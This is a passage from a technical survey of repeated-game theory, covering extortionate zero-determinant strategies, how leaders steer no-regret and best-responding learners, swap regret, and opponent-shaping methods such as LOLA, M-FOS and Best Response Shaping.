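Press and Dyson tested whether a simple learner would learn to cooperate fully. Their leader kept to an extortionate policy with χ = 5. The responder, which had no model of the leader, repeatedly made small changes to its four probabilities in a direction that raised its score. Press and Dyson plotted ten runs, which differed in how easily the responder could change each probability. In all ten, the leader reached its maximum score of 3.94, while the responder got 1.59. They also tried many more runs that they did not plot, and none got stuck before reaching that point.

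They had no proof that this always happens. Chen and Zinger proved it in 2014, according to *Payoff landscapes and the robustness of selfish optimization in iterated games* (Mirani and McAvoy, 2021). A responder that keeps improving its score until no small change helps ends up cooperating, whichever route it takes. The theorem covers every zero-determinant policy that makes the two scores rise together, including generous ones. It requires that players who take turns exploiting each other score less than they would from mutual cooperation and more than from mutual defection. The payoffs here meet that condition, since taking turns averages 2.5.

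Mirani and McAvoy show that in prisoner's dilemmas where taking turns pays more than mutual cooperation, or less than mutual defection, the learner often stops at a policy that no small change improves but that is not its best reply. This can also happen with the usual payoffs when the leader's memory-one policy is not zero-determinant. A leader therefore cannot ensure that a learner will cooperate just by making cooperation the best reply, although Mirani and McAvoy found that some noise in the learning or the play reduces the problem.

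Press and Dyson distinguished responders that only optimise from responders that realise the leader might change its policy. The second kind can refuse to cooperate in the hope of better terms, as people do when they reject a low offer in a bargaining game, but refusing achieves nothing if the leader is committed to its policy.

### Extortioners among their own kind

Press and Dyson claimed in their title that some strategies "dominate any evolutionary opponent", and much of the criticism concerned the word "evolutionary". They meant a single opponent that adjusts its policy to raise its own score. In biology, evolution happens in populations, where a successful policy spreads and increasingly meets copies of itself. When two extortioners meet, both earn only the payoff for mutual defection, as Adami and Hintze confirm, because each requires a surplus χ times as large as the other's, which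 is possible only if both surpluses are zero.

In *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Shulman (2012) objected to press coverage claiming that selfishness had beaten tit-for-tat. Tit-for-tat owes its reputation to tournaments, where it never outscores its opponent but collects many points from mutual cooperation. Against an extortioner, it falls into mutual defection. Shulman describes a tournament of about 20 policies that Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin ran in 2012. An extortioner with χ = 2 won more matches than any policy except constant defection, but it came second to last in total points, again next to constant defection.

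Adami and Hintze show how a policy can win every match and still die out. They matched the policy that holds each opponent's average payoff to 2 with win-stay-lose-shift, which repeats its last action after a payoff of 3 or 5 and changes it after 0 or 1. The first policy averages about 2.45 against win-stay-lose-shift, which gets 2. But win-stay-lose-shift earns 3 against copies of itself, while the first policy earns only 2 against its own copies. In their model of a large population, win-stay-lose-shift took over even when it started with a tenth of the players.

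A policy that recognised copies of itself could avoid this problem by cooperating with them and controlling everyone else's score. Adami and Hintze calculate that such a policy would displace constant defection if it started as more than 20% of the population. They expect the advantage to be short-lived, because opponents would evolve to imitate or detect the signal that copies use to recognise each other.

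Hilbe and colleagues simulated populations in which players copied successful neighbours and occasionally tried a random memory-one policy. With their settings, extortion did better than chance only in populations of about ten or fewer. In a very small group, beating one's opponent matters more than scoring well, and an extortioner never scores less than its opponent in the long run. Extortion still had a temporary role in larger groups, because extortioners do as well as unconditional defectors when the two meet and so can spread by chance in a population of defectors. Once defectors are rare, win-stay-lose-shift can displace the extortioners, and the population becomes cooperative.

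### From extortion to generosity

The policies that do last belong to the same mathematical family. A generous zero-determinant policy measures scores from mutual cooperation instead of mutual defection, and it accepts the larger share of any loss:

> 3 − s₁ = χ (3 − s₂), with χ greater than 1

The best reply to a generous policy is also to cooperate, but both players then get 3. If the opponent defects, the generous player loses more than the opponent does. In *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Stewart and Plotkin (2013) simulated a thousand populations of 100 players that all began with extortionate policies. When players could change only to other zero-determinant policies, the populations moved on average from extortion to generosity. When any memory-one policy could appear, larger populations spent over 100 times as long near the most robust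 generous policies as expected by chance.

In a population of N players where payoffs only weakly influence who copies whom, a generous policy is robust, meaning that selection will not replace it, as long as χ is at most (2N − 1)/(N + 1). (Stewart and Plotkin define χ as the reciprocal of Press and Dyson's, so their formula is the reciprocal of this one.) For 100 players, this means the generous player can bear at most 1.97 times its opponent's loss.

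These findings are weak evidence against extortion by one leader facing one best responder, since that leader never has to play against itself. A model by Hilbe and colleagues comes closer to this case. In it, hosts play the prisoner's dilemma with the microbes living inside them, and each side evolves in its own population. Neither side could extort the other when both evolved at the same speed. When the microbes adapted faster, they did better at first, but in the long run the hosts learned to extort them and took more than 90% of the surplus on average.

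The slower population does well because its slowness in effect commits it to extortion. Extortion makes the other side cooperate. A population that adapts quickly would then switch to constant defection to exploit the cooperators, which would remove their reason to cooperate, but the hosts changed too slowly to do this. Training a leader in two loops creates a similar difference in speed, since the responder adapts fully between the leader's adjustments.

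### Games that end

Most of these results concern games that never end. Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, find what a player can enforce when the game continues after each round only with some probability λ. A leader enforces its equation by correcting in later rounds for what happened in earlier ones, so it needs the game to last long enough. For the payoffs used here and χ above 1, their formula requires λ to be at least

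> 1 − 2(χ − 1)/(4χ + 1)

For χ = 3 this is 9/13, or an average game of only 3.25 rounds. The leader must open with defection, but if the responder always cooperates, the leader still expects 3.73 points per round and the responder 1.91. Milder extortion requires longer games, averaging at least 27 rounds for χ = 1.1, and no player can guarantee equal scores in a game that is sure to end eventually. For example, tit-for-tat falls 5 points behind a constant defector in the first round and never catches up. That gap disappears from the average score only if the game is endless.

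Dimou and McAvoy also show that if any policy, however elaborate, can enforce a given relation between expected payoffs, so can a simple one that uses only the opponent's last action and the leader's own last probabilities. This holds for any finite set of actions and for games in which the players have different payoffs. A computer can efficiently determine whether a relation is enforceable, how long the game must last and which policy will enforce it. The paper's examples include hawk-dove, a contest over a resource that closely resembles chicken, and a game with several levels of cooperation.

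*Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense* (2026) applies zero-determinant policies, including extortion, to a security game in which a defender commits to a policy and an attacker plays a best response to it.

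## Can an opponent that learns to best-respond be steered?

A responder that knows the leader's policy can reply to it at once. Most opponents have to learn the policy from how the leader plays, which gives the leader a chance to influence what they learn.

Drew Fudenberg and David Levine proved in 1989 that a patient leader can secure nearly its commitment payoff even without a binding commitment. Wolitzky (2024) sets out their model in *Lecture 9* of an MIT game theory course. A long-lived leader meets a new opponent every round. Each opponent sees the whole history, cares only about its own round, and thinks there is a small chance that the leader is a type that always plays one particular action.

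In the U/D game, the leader wants opponents to expect D, because they then play R and it earns 2. An opponent plays R if it thinks D is more likely than U. Suppose the first opponent thinks there is a 1% chance that the leader is a type that always plays D. Each time an opponent thinks D is less likely than U and the leader plays D anyway, Bayes' rule more than doubles that chance for later opponents. Starting from 1%, the chance can double at most six times without exceeding 100%. A leader that always plays D therefore meets at most six opponents who play L, however long the game lasts. It earns 0 in those rounds and 2 in the rest. The leader can always choose to do this, so if it is sufficiently patient, it earns nearly 2 or more in every Nash equilibrium.

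More generally, suppose that opponents give the desired reply whenever they expect D with probability at least q, and that they initially assign probability μ to the leader being the committed type. If the leader always plays D, they fail to give that reply in at most log μ / log q rounds. They only need to expect D in the next round, even if they doubt that the leader is committed.

Fudenberg and Levine extended the result in 1992 to mixed commitments and to opponents who see the leader's actions through noise. With noise, once opponents firmly expect D, the leader can occasionally play U and collect 3. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson showed in 2004 that such lapses eventually destroy the leader's reputation, but a patient leader's average payoff depends mostly on the rounds before that happens.

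Long-lived opponents are harder to lead. Such an opponent may expect the leader to play D in the next round and still not play R, because it suspects that the leader would punish it afterwards. Playing D cannot dispel this suspicion, since the opponent never sees how the leader would respond to R.

### Bully and Godfather

The opponents in that model know the game and reason about probabilities. Littman and Stone tried leading two Q-learners, much simpler opponents that do neither. Q0 had no memory of earlier rounds, while Q1 remembered its own last action. Both picked an action at random 10% of the time to keep exploring.

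Their two leaders, Bully and Godfather, follow fixed rules. Bully works out the opponent's best reply to each of its own actions, then always plays the action that gives it the highest payoff against that reply. Godfather looks for a pair of actions that gives both players more than their security levels, and starts by playing its half of the pair. Whenever the opponent doesn't play the other half, Godfather holds it to its security level in the next round. In the prisoner's dilemma, Bully always defects and Godfather plays tit-for-tat. In chicken, Bully always goes straight, while Godfather swerves unless the opponent went straight in the previous round.

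Each pair played 30,000 rounds. The table gives average payoffs over the last 5,000 rounds of 100 runs.

| Player | Chicken against Q0 | Chicken against Q1 | Prisoner's dilemma against Q0 | Prisoner's dilemma against Q1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bully | 3.38 | 3.37 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Godfather | 2.85 | 2.95 | 1.38 | 2.95 |
| Q0 | 2.45 | 2.39 | 1.18 | 1.17 |
| Q1 | 2.54 | 2.87 | 1.16 | 1.20 |

In chicken, Bully scored as well as the learners' random moves allowed. A learner that has learned to yield still goes straight in 5% of rounds, so Bully can expect 0.95 × 3.5 + 0.05 × 1 = 3.375, while the learner gets about 1.48. When two memoryless learners met, each run tended to settle on one of the two unequal equilibria, and which learner yielded was random. Their average payoff was 2.45.

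Godfather earned less than Bully in chicken, but its opponent did far better. By the same arithmetic, Q1 earned about 2.95 against Godfather, twice what it got against Bully. In the prisoner's dilemma, only the pairing of Godfather and Q1 reached mutual cooperation. Q0 mostly kept defecting because it could not connect Godfather's defections with its own previous move. Godfather's threat requires an opponent with that memory, which Bully's strategy does not.

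### People against learning programs

Bully and Godfather have the other player's payoffs and a theory of how it behaves. Dürsch and colleagues asked whether people could find out for themselves how to lead a learner. More than 600 people played the two-firm quantity game for 40 rounds against one of five programs. They knew that they faced a program, but not which one:

- The best-response program replied to the person's last quantity.
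- The fictitious play program chose a best response to the frequencies of all the person's past quantities.
- The imitation program copied whichever of the last two quantities, its own or the person's, had earned more.
- The reinforcement program favoured quantities close to those that had paid well before.
- The trial-and-error program moved its quantity in steps of 4 and turned round when its profit fell.

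Most of the rules included some noise to make them harder to guess. At the Cournot equilibrium, each side would have produced 36 units and earned 1,296 per round. The quantities below come from the main online sessions, and the profits come from all sessions combined.

| Program | People's mean quantity | Program's mean quantity | People's average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 52.0 | 27.8 | Just under 1,296 on a first attempt, more on repeats |
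| Fictitious play | 46.1 | 31.9 | Just under 1,296 on a first attempt, more on repeats |
| Trial and error | 49.0 | 32.1 | Just under 1,296 on a first attempt |
| Reinforcement | 47.5 | 35.7 | Lower on a first attempt, with a very wide range |
| Imitation | 46.4 | 48.4 | Less than half of that against the first three |

People earned substantially more than every program except imitation. Against the best-response program, the usual method was to produce a lot and wait. Of those playing it for the first time, 19% produced at least 50 units in 36 or more of the 40 rounds, as did 32% of repeat players. The highest scorer against this program produced 55 units every round, and the program settled close to the follower's 27.

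Another player did better than a committed leader would by repeating a cycle of four quantities with slight variations. Without the variations, the cycle is as follows:

| Person's quantity | Program's quantity | Person's profit | Program's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 33 | −108 | −33 |
| 70 | 0 | 2,660 | 0 |
| 54 | 19 | 1,890 | 665 |
| 42 | 27 | 1,638 | 1,053 |

The player floods the market in one round, which drives the program out of it in the next, and then cuts production step by step, always a round ahead of the program's recovery. The player's comments to the experimenters were "tried to trick him" and "tricked him". The player averages a profit of 1,520 per round, compared with 1,458 for a committed leader. The program averages about 421, well below the 729 it would earn as an ordinary follower. It earns so little because it expects the player to repeat the last quantity, which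 a committed leader would do but the cycling player never does. The best possible cycle (108, 68, 54, 41) would earn the player only 2 more per round.

One flooded round has little effect on fictitious play, because the program averages it with all earlier rounds. People had to keep their output high for many rounds before the program cut its own. Fictitious play earned the most of the five programs, and its profit levelled off above 1,000.

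The imitation program was hard to exploit because it did not cut production when its rival produced a lot. As long as the price is above cost, the firm that produces more also earns more, so the program copied large quantities. A person who produced 54 units would soon face 54 in return, which left both sides with no profit. Even the best players failed to reach 1,296 against it, and on average it earned slightly more than they did. But its profits also fell as the game went on, so imitation is a poor model of an opponent whose goal is more to earn a high profit than to out-earn its rival. Among repeat players, 16% found a better approach. They opened with five rounds of 30 units or fewer, apparently so that the program would copy a low quantity.

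People could have earned high profits by steering the programs or just by forecasting their moves well. To separate these explanations, Dürsch and colleagues simulated a player who foresees the program's next move perfectly, including noise, but ignores how its own choice affects later rounds. Repeat players earned more than this simulated player against the best-response, trial-and-error and reinforcement programs. This is strong evidence that they steered the best-response program. Luck played a larger part in the reinforcement results. Nine of the ten highest scorers faced that program, and in the top game it had become stuck at around 10 units.

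The size of the effect is less certain. Online players competed only for a place on a high-score list, and they could choose whether to play again. Those who played for cash in a laboratory produced an average of 42.3 units, less than the 48.7 online but still more than the equilibrium quantity. People may also produce less against human opponents. In an earlier experiment with a similar design and human opponents, average output was about 9% below equilibrium, compared with 33% above it here.

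### What a no-regret learner is promised

None of these programs came with a guarantee against a clever opponent. The standard guarantee in learning theory concerns regret, the difference between what a learner earned and what its best single action would have earned against the same moves by the opponent. If the leader played a₁, a₂, … and the learner played b₁, b₂, …, then after T rounds:

> Regret = max over b of Σₜ u₂(aₜ, b) − Σₜ u₂(aₜ, bₜ)

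An algorithm is no-regret if its average regret per round shrinks towards zero whatever the opponent does. Fictitious play is not no-regret, because in matching pennies an opponent that can calculate the algorithm's next move wins every round, while the better of always playing heads and always playing tails would at least have broken even. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) shows that every deterministic algorithm has this weakness.

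A learning opponent can keep its regret low by randomising. The multiplicative weights algorithm chooses each action with a probability that grows exponentially with the total payoff that action would have earned so far. With k actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, its average regret over n rounds is at most 2√(ln k / n). For three actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 0.02 per round.

A leader can still get its commitment payoff from such a learner. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove that the leader only has to play its commitment policy, adjusted slightly to break ties, in every round. The learner then faces an unchanging opponent and must end up playing the best reply almost always. The proof assumes a single learner with no weakly dominated actions, which are actions that some mix of the others always matches or beats. *Playing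 against no-regret players* (2022) gives a game with two learners in which the leader earns strictly less than its commitment payoff.

### Pushing a learner below the commitment outcome

Regret is measured against the moves the leader actually made, regardless of whether the leader chose them to mislead the learner. A leader can therefore do better by misleading the learner than by committing to a fixed strategy. The game below changes a few payoffs in an example by Deng and colleagues to make the learner's loss visible.

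| Steering game | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader plays Top | 0.1, 1.1 | −2, 0 | −2, 1 |
| Leader plays Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader would like to play Bottom against Right, but the best reply to Bottom is Middle. To make Right a best reply, the leader has to play Top at least half the time, and then it earns at most 0 on average. Its best commitment is to always play Top. The learner replies with Left, and the leader earns 0.1 while the learner earns 1.1.

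Now suppose the learner uses fictitious play, which means it chooses the action that would have earned the most so far. The leader plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for another 500.

| Rounds | Leader plays | Learner plays | Leader earns per round | Learner earns per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | Top | Left | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| 501–550 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −1 |
| 551–1,000 | Bottom | Right | 2 | 0 |
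| Average | | | 0.95 | 0.5 |

After 500 rounds, Left would have earned 550 points, Right 500 and Middle none. Once the leader switches to Bottom, Left loses its lead within 50 rounds. Middle is now the best reply and gains a point per round, but it starts 500 points behind Right and catches up only as the game ends. The learner therefore plays Right for 450 rounds because of what the leader did in the first half.

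The leader earns more than nine times its commitment payoff, and the learner gets less than half of what it would have got from a committed leader. Yet the learner has no regret, because no single action would have earned more than 500 against those 1,000 moves, or 0.5 per move, which is also its security level in this game. A no-regret algorithm ensures that a player gets its security level in the long run, but here it ensures nothing more.

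Multiplicative weights switches more gradually than fictitious play, but in a long game the result is nearly the same. Both are close to mean-based learning, in which an action is rarely played once its total payoff has fallen well behind the best. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) introduced this idea and studied a seller who faces a mean-based buyer in repeated auctions. At a fixed price, a buyer who values the item at more than the price keeps the difference, but a seller who varies the terms can take almost all of the buyer's value. The seller gives the item away in early rounds to attract high bids, then charges high prices while bidding high still has the best total payoff for the buyer.

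That auction is unusual because it tempts buyers to bid more than the item is worth to them. If buyers never overbid and the format gives them no reason to, the seller cannot take everything, but it can still earn more than it would with the best fixed price by starting with a high minimum bid and lowering it over time. The question has some practical importance. Earlier research cited by Braverman and colleagues found that most advertisers in Bing's auctions behaved in a way consistent with no-regret learning.

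### Why low swap regret caps the leader's gain

The learner in the steering game could have noticed its mistake by looking separately at the rounds in which it played Right. The leader played Bottom in all 450 of them, so Middle would have earned the learner 450 more points. Swap regret measures this kind of loss. For each action, we calculate how many more points the learner could have earned by switching to one other action in all the rounds where it played that action, then add up these gains. Here the swap regret is 450 points, or 0.45 per round, while the ordinary regret is zero.

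Deng and colleagues prove that a leader cannot average more than the payoff from its best commitment against a learner whose average swap regret shrinks to zero. Suppose x is the mix of actions the leader used in the rounds when the learner played some action b. Low swap regret means that b was close to a best reply to x. The leader therefore earned about what it would have earned by committing to x and receiving b in reply, which is at most the payoff from its best commitment. This holds for each of the learner's actions, so it also holds for the leader's average over the whole game.

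Hartline describes a method by Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour that turns ordinary no-regret algorithms into ones with low swap regret. It runs a separate copy of the algorithm for each action and updates that copy using only the rounds in which the action is played. In the steering game, the copy for Right would not use the first 500 rounds. It would learn only from rounds in which the other player chose Bottom, and would soon recommend Middle.

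The cap can take a long time to take effect. If the learner's average swap regret is r, the leader can exceed its commitment payoff by up to C × r, where C depends on the game and may be very large. Hartline gives an example in which the leader earns 1 when the learner plays Left, and the learner would gain only ε by playing Right instead. With ε = 0.01, an average swap regret of just 0.005 could give the leader 0.5 per round. A learner that is slow to detect small differences in its own payoff may therefore let the leader gain a lot.

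Low swap regret is also necessary to prevent this kind of exploitation. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves that for any algorithm without it, there is some game in which a leader can earn substantially more than it would by committing to a strategy. According to Hartline, games with private information or several moves per round require stronger conditions. For players with spending limits, *Learning vs. Optimizing Players in Budgeted Games* (2026) provides an algorithm that limits how much the leader can gain. The leader's total payoff exceeds a budgeted version of its commitment payoff by at most an amount that grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

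When the learner has only two actions, ordinary no-regret learning implies low swap regret. The cap therefore applies to any no-regret learner in the U/D game, but it does little to protect the learner there, because a leader can still hold the learner to about 0.5 by committing to a nearly even mix.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the one-shot commitment payoff is 1, and no leader, not even Godfather, can average more than that against a no-regret learner. Defecting earns more against either move, so a no-regret learner defects almost all the time. Q1 learned that cooperating now makes Godfather cooperate in the next round, but a no-regret learner doesn't account for this effect. This protects the learner from extortion, but the learner also misses the 3 points per round it could have earned against tit-for-tat.

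A responder that considers the leader's whole plan can be steered much further. In *Efficient Stackelberg Strategies for Finitely Repeated Games*, Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Kearns (2024) let the leader commit to an algorithm for the entire game, and the responder then finds the best reply to it. The leader schedules both players' moves and threatens to hold the responder to its security level if it deviates. The responder's worst rounds come first and its best ones last, so it always has a reason to keep following the schedule. In a long prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here, the leader's average payoff approaches 13/3, the same limit as for extortion.

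Whether a player should want low swap regret depends on which opponents it expects to face. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) compares algorithms for a learner that does not know the leader's payoffs. No other algorithm does at least as well as a low-swap-regret algorithm against every possible leader and substantially better against some. Multiplicative weights lacks this property in many games. But low-swap-regret algorithms are not the only ones that have it, and the paper cites work on contracts in which both sides gain when the learner uses an algorithm that the leader can manipulate.

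When both players keep their swap regret low, at least one of them could usually earn substantially more by committing to a fixed strategy instead. Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli (2023) prove this in *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* for almost every game where no pair of single actions forms a Nash equilibrium. Zero-sum games are an important exception.

### How hard is it to steer well?

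The leader in the steering game needed only a simple two-phase plan, but Deng and colleagues describe finding the best plan as a control problem. The learner's running totals determine what it does next, and each move by the leader changes those totals. They leave open how to solve this problem.

There is probably no efficient method for large games. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (2025) proves that, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe to be false, no fast algorithm can always find a nearly optimal plan against a learner that uses multiplicative weights. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, extend this to a broad class of mean-based learners and show that the task remains hard even if the leader may randomise in every round.

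The proof turns a network into a game. For each point in the network, the leader can use some rounds to make one of the learner's actions attractive, then collect a reward while the learner plays it. If the leader has already done this for a neighbouring point, the learner is drawn instead to an "alarm" action that gives the leader no reward. To do well, the leader therefore has to find a large set of points with no links between them, which is a well-known hard problem.

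These results give a learner little protection in practice. They concern the worst case in games where the number of actions grows with the number of rounds, and they rule out only near-optimal plans. A leader can beat its commitment payoff with a much cruder plan, as it does in the steering game.

In zero-sum games, by contrast, steering is easy but gains the leader little. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that a leader who best-responds to the learner's current mix each round falls short of the best possible total by at most the learner's regret. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) constructs plans that force common no-regret algorithms to incur as much regret as their guarantees allow, up to a constant factor. With a well-chosen learning rate, this regret is proportional to the square root of the number of rounds, so the leader's gain per round still shrinks to zero.

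All these plans assume that the leader knows the learner's payoffs. If it does not, it has to try out policies and see which replies they produce, which is harder against a mean-based learner than against one with low swap regret. Brown and colleagues construct games in which the number of rounds a leader needs to reach its commitment payoff against one mean-based learner is exponential in the leader's number of actions. Each new policy has to outweigh everything in the learner's totals before the reply changes, so every test takes longer than the one before. In the same games, a leader can reach that payoff against any learner with low swap regret in a polynomial number of rounds.

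## What do neural agents learn when trained against a best responder?

Bully, Godfather and the leader in the steering game follow plans that people worked out in advance. A neural network has to find its plan by trial and reward, and with ordinary training it rarely does. Two networks that learn the repeated prisoner's dilemma together, each treating the other as part of a fixed environment, typically end up defecting in every round. Since 2017, researchers have tried to fix this by building the opponent's reply into the agent's training. The first methods accounted for one learning step by the opponent, and later ones for a whole learning run. A method from 2024 instead uses a network that predicts the best response. Agents trained in these ways learn to make an opponent cooperate, but whether they cooperate in return depends heavily on which other agents they meet in training.

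Most of the experiments use a prisoner's dilemma with negative payoffs. Mutual cooperation gives each player −1, and mutual defection gives each −2. If only one player defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. Cooperating therefore always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2.

### Anticipating one learning step

A naive learner adjusts its parameters θ₁ to raise its return R₁(θ₁, θ₂), treating the opponent's parameters θ₂ as fixed. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), or LOLA, the agent instead raises the return it would get after the opponent's next learning step:

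> R₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), where Δθ₂ = η × the gradient of R₂(θ₁, θ₂) with respect to θ₂

Here η is the opponent's learning rate. The step Δθ₂ depends on θ₁ because the opponent learns by playing against the agent. LOLA includes this dependence in the agent's gradient, so the agent can learn to change the direction of the opponent's learning.

In a simplified case, suppose the agent cooperates with probability ½ + r/2 if the opponent has just cooperated and ½ − r/2 if it has just defected, so that r measures how closely the agent copies. The opponent cooperates half the time at random. Raising r does not change the agent's current return, since the agent still cooperates in half of all rounds, so a naive learner has no reason to raise it. But r changes what the opponent learns. With each extra cooperative move, the opponent loses 1 point and, through the agent's copying, gains 2r points in the next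 round. It therefore learns to defect more if r is below ½ and to cooperate more if r is above ½. LOLA's extra term takes this learning into account and pushes r upwards, towards tit-for-tat, which is roughly the policy that LOLA agents learned when they played each other.

A LOLA update depends on how a network represents its policy, because the same change in behavior may require a small parameter change in one network and a large one in another. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), or POLA, removes this dependence. Each POLA update solves a small optimization problem that raises the return while keeping the new policy close to the old one in behavior, not just in parameters. This made it possible to train larger networks in games with more complicated states.

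Both methods look only a few steps ahead, and LOLA also assumes that its opponent is naive. *COLA* (2022) describes LOLA agents as "arrogant" because they expect to shape an opponent without having to adapt to being shaped. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) tests LOLA in a version of chicken in which each driver loses 100 points in a crash. After one update, a LOLA agent usually went straight to make its opponent swerve. This worked against most learners, but two LOLA agents averaged −85.96 against each other. Looking one step ahead can also fall short when only one player needs to lead. *Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (Qiao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a game in which LOLA settles at an equilibrium where the players get 2 and 1, although they would get 3 and 2 at the Stackelberg outcome.

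### Covering the whole learning run

Balaguer and colleagues lengthened the horizon by training a fixed policy against an opponent that keeps learning. They could improve the policy either by differentiating through all of the opponent's learning steps or by an evolutionary search, which restarts the opponent's learning for each candidate policy. Both methods require a great deal of computation with large networks.

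M-FOS, a method from Lu and colleagues, treats the opponent's learning run as a larger game in which each move is a policy for a whole episode of the prisoner's dilemma. The opponent learns from each episode, and M-FOS then chooses its next policy based on both agents' current policies. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm can train M-FOS to maximise its total return over 100 episodes without a model of how the opponent learns.

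| Pairing | First agent's average | Second agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA against a naive learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS against a naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS against LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS against M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

The naive learner got less than the −2 it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. No fixed policy can push an exact best responder below −2, so Lu and colleagues also trained M-FOS against a close approximation of one. This opponent saw M-FOS's next policy in advance and took a thousand gradient steps towards the best reply. M-FOS averaged −0.71 against it and learned a policy close to the extortion that Press and Dyson had described. If the responder cooperated throughout, it averaged about −1.58, so M-FOS's surplus over mutual defection was roughly three times the responder's, as in the worked example with χ = 3. The most a fixed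 policy could have earned against an exact best responder is −0.5.

M-FOS did better against the naive learner because that learner adapted slowly. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated, then alternated between something like extortion and plain defection, much as the best human player in the quantity game cycled through outputs. Even in matching pennies, where commitment gives no advantage, M-FOS won 0.20 points per round from a naive learner, while LOLA won only 0.02.

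M-FOS's victory over LOLA is less secure than it looks in the table. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS with two optimisers and reported the better result for each pairing. The −0.73 came from a genetic algorithm. With proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, M-FOS got −1.03 and LOLA −1.02, which are the scores of ordinary cooperation. In chicken, LOLA beat M-FOS by 0.87 to −0.94 when M-FOS had to start from a random policy. When M-FOS could also choose its opening policy, it won by 0.5 to −1.5. The agent that committed first did better in both cases, as one would expect in chicken.

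M-FOS learned to cooperate with itself only when Lu and colleagues first trained it against naive learners, then gradually replaced them with other M-FOS agents.

### Training against a "detective"

POLA looks only a few optimisation steps ahead, so an opponent that keeps optimising beyond them can exploit it. To prevent this, Best Response Shaping trains the agent against an approximate best responder, which Aghajohari and colleagues call the detective. The detective plays the responder in the nested problem. It is a single network trained to respond well to many different policies, so the researchers do not have to train a new responder each time the leader changes.

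The detective needs some description of the policy it faces. At each point in the game, it simulates 16 four-step continuations against the agent. In each one, it tries a particular action and then moves at random, to estimate what each action would lead to. If the agent retaliates, actions that harm the agent tend to score badly. The detective combines these estimates with its observations of the game and chooses its move.

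The detective has to play against many different policies to learn how its replies should vary with the agent's policy. Aghajohari and colleagues had it play against the last 512 versions of the agent, with a little random noise added to their parameters. Without the stored versions and the noise, the final agents behaved much the same on average but varied more between runs.

The agent learns by policy gradient, which makes actions more likely if high returns follow them. Let a and b be the agent's and the detective's actions, and s the state. The agent's update follows the average over many games of

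> R₁ × Σₜ [ ∇ log π₁(aₜ | sₜ) + ∇ log π₂(bₜ | π₁, sₜ) ]

where both gradients are with respect to the agent's parameters θ₁. The first term is the usual one. The second is the leader's indirect effect on its own return, which exists here because the detective's action probabilities depend on its simulations of the agent. It pushes the agent towards policies that prompt the detective to act in the agent's favor.

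In the third part of the training, the agent plays against a copy of itself instead of the detective, and the update changes both copies together to improve the agent's return. Aghajohari and colleagues added this self-play term because they wanted agents that cooperate with others like themselves.

### Results in the Coin Game

The main test was the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player move around a grid of nine squares collecting red and blue coins. A player earns 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's color, the other player loses 2 points. Two players who take every coin they can average zero points, so both do better if they leave each other's coins alone. Defecting takes several moves, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, so an agent must first learn to collect coins and then learn which ones to leave.

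| First player | Second player | First player's average return |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Always cooperates | 0.34 |
| Best Response Shaping | Copy of itself | 0.33 |
| POLA | Copy of itself | 0.23 |
| POLA | Always defects | −0.03 |
| Best Response Shaping | Always defects | −0.11 |
| Always cooperates | Always defects | −0.31 |

Aghajohari and colleagues then tested the trained agents against a tree-search opponent. Before each move, the opponent simulates many continuations against the actual agent and looks for the action with the highest return, so it approximates a best response without any training. It cooperated fully with the new agents, and both sides scored close to 0.34. Against POLA agents, it took some of their coins and scored higher than it would have by always cooperating.

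POLA's six training runs failed in two ways. Two runs produced agents that exploited unconditional cooperators but could not cooperate with copies of themselves. The other four produced agents that cooperated with copies of themselves but let the tree search exploit them. In games between the two kinds of agent, a POLA agent took a coin from a cooperating opponent 950 times, and the opponent retaliated on its next turn in 798 of those cases. The opponent took a coin from a cooperating POLA agent only 72 times, and the POLA agent retaliated on its next turn in 22 of those cases.

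POLA lost less than the new agents to a player that always defects, though the new agents lost far less than an unconditional cooperator would. Their advantage is specific to opponents that look for the best reply, which is the kind they were trained against.

### What happens without self-play

To find out what the self-play term contributed, Aghajohari and colleagues trained agents without it. These agents got high returns against the tree search, but the search earned considerably less from them than from the original agents. It cooperated often and got only a little cooperation in return, though it still earned more than it would have by always defecting. The agents trained without self-play also exploited players who always cooperated, and they failed to cooperate with copies of themselves.

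A smaller experiment shows the incentive. Agents played a six-round prisoner's dilemma and saw only the moves of the previous round. The responder was now a search program that tried every sequence of its own moves and chose the best. Agents trained with self-play learned tit-for-tat, while those trained without it learned to defect in the first round and then copy the opponent, a policy that Aghajohari and colleagues call cynic-tit-for-tat.

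Against tit-for-tat, the best reply is to cooperate for five rounds and defect in the sixth, when the agent can no longer retaliate. The responder gets 5 × −1 + 0 = −5, and the agent gets 5 × −1 − 3 = −8.

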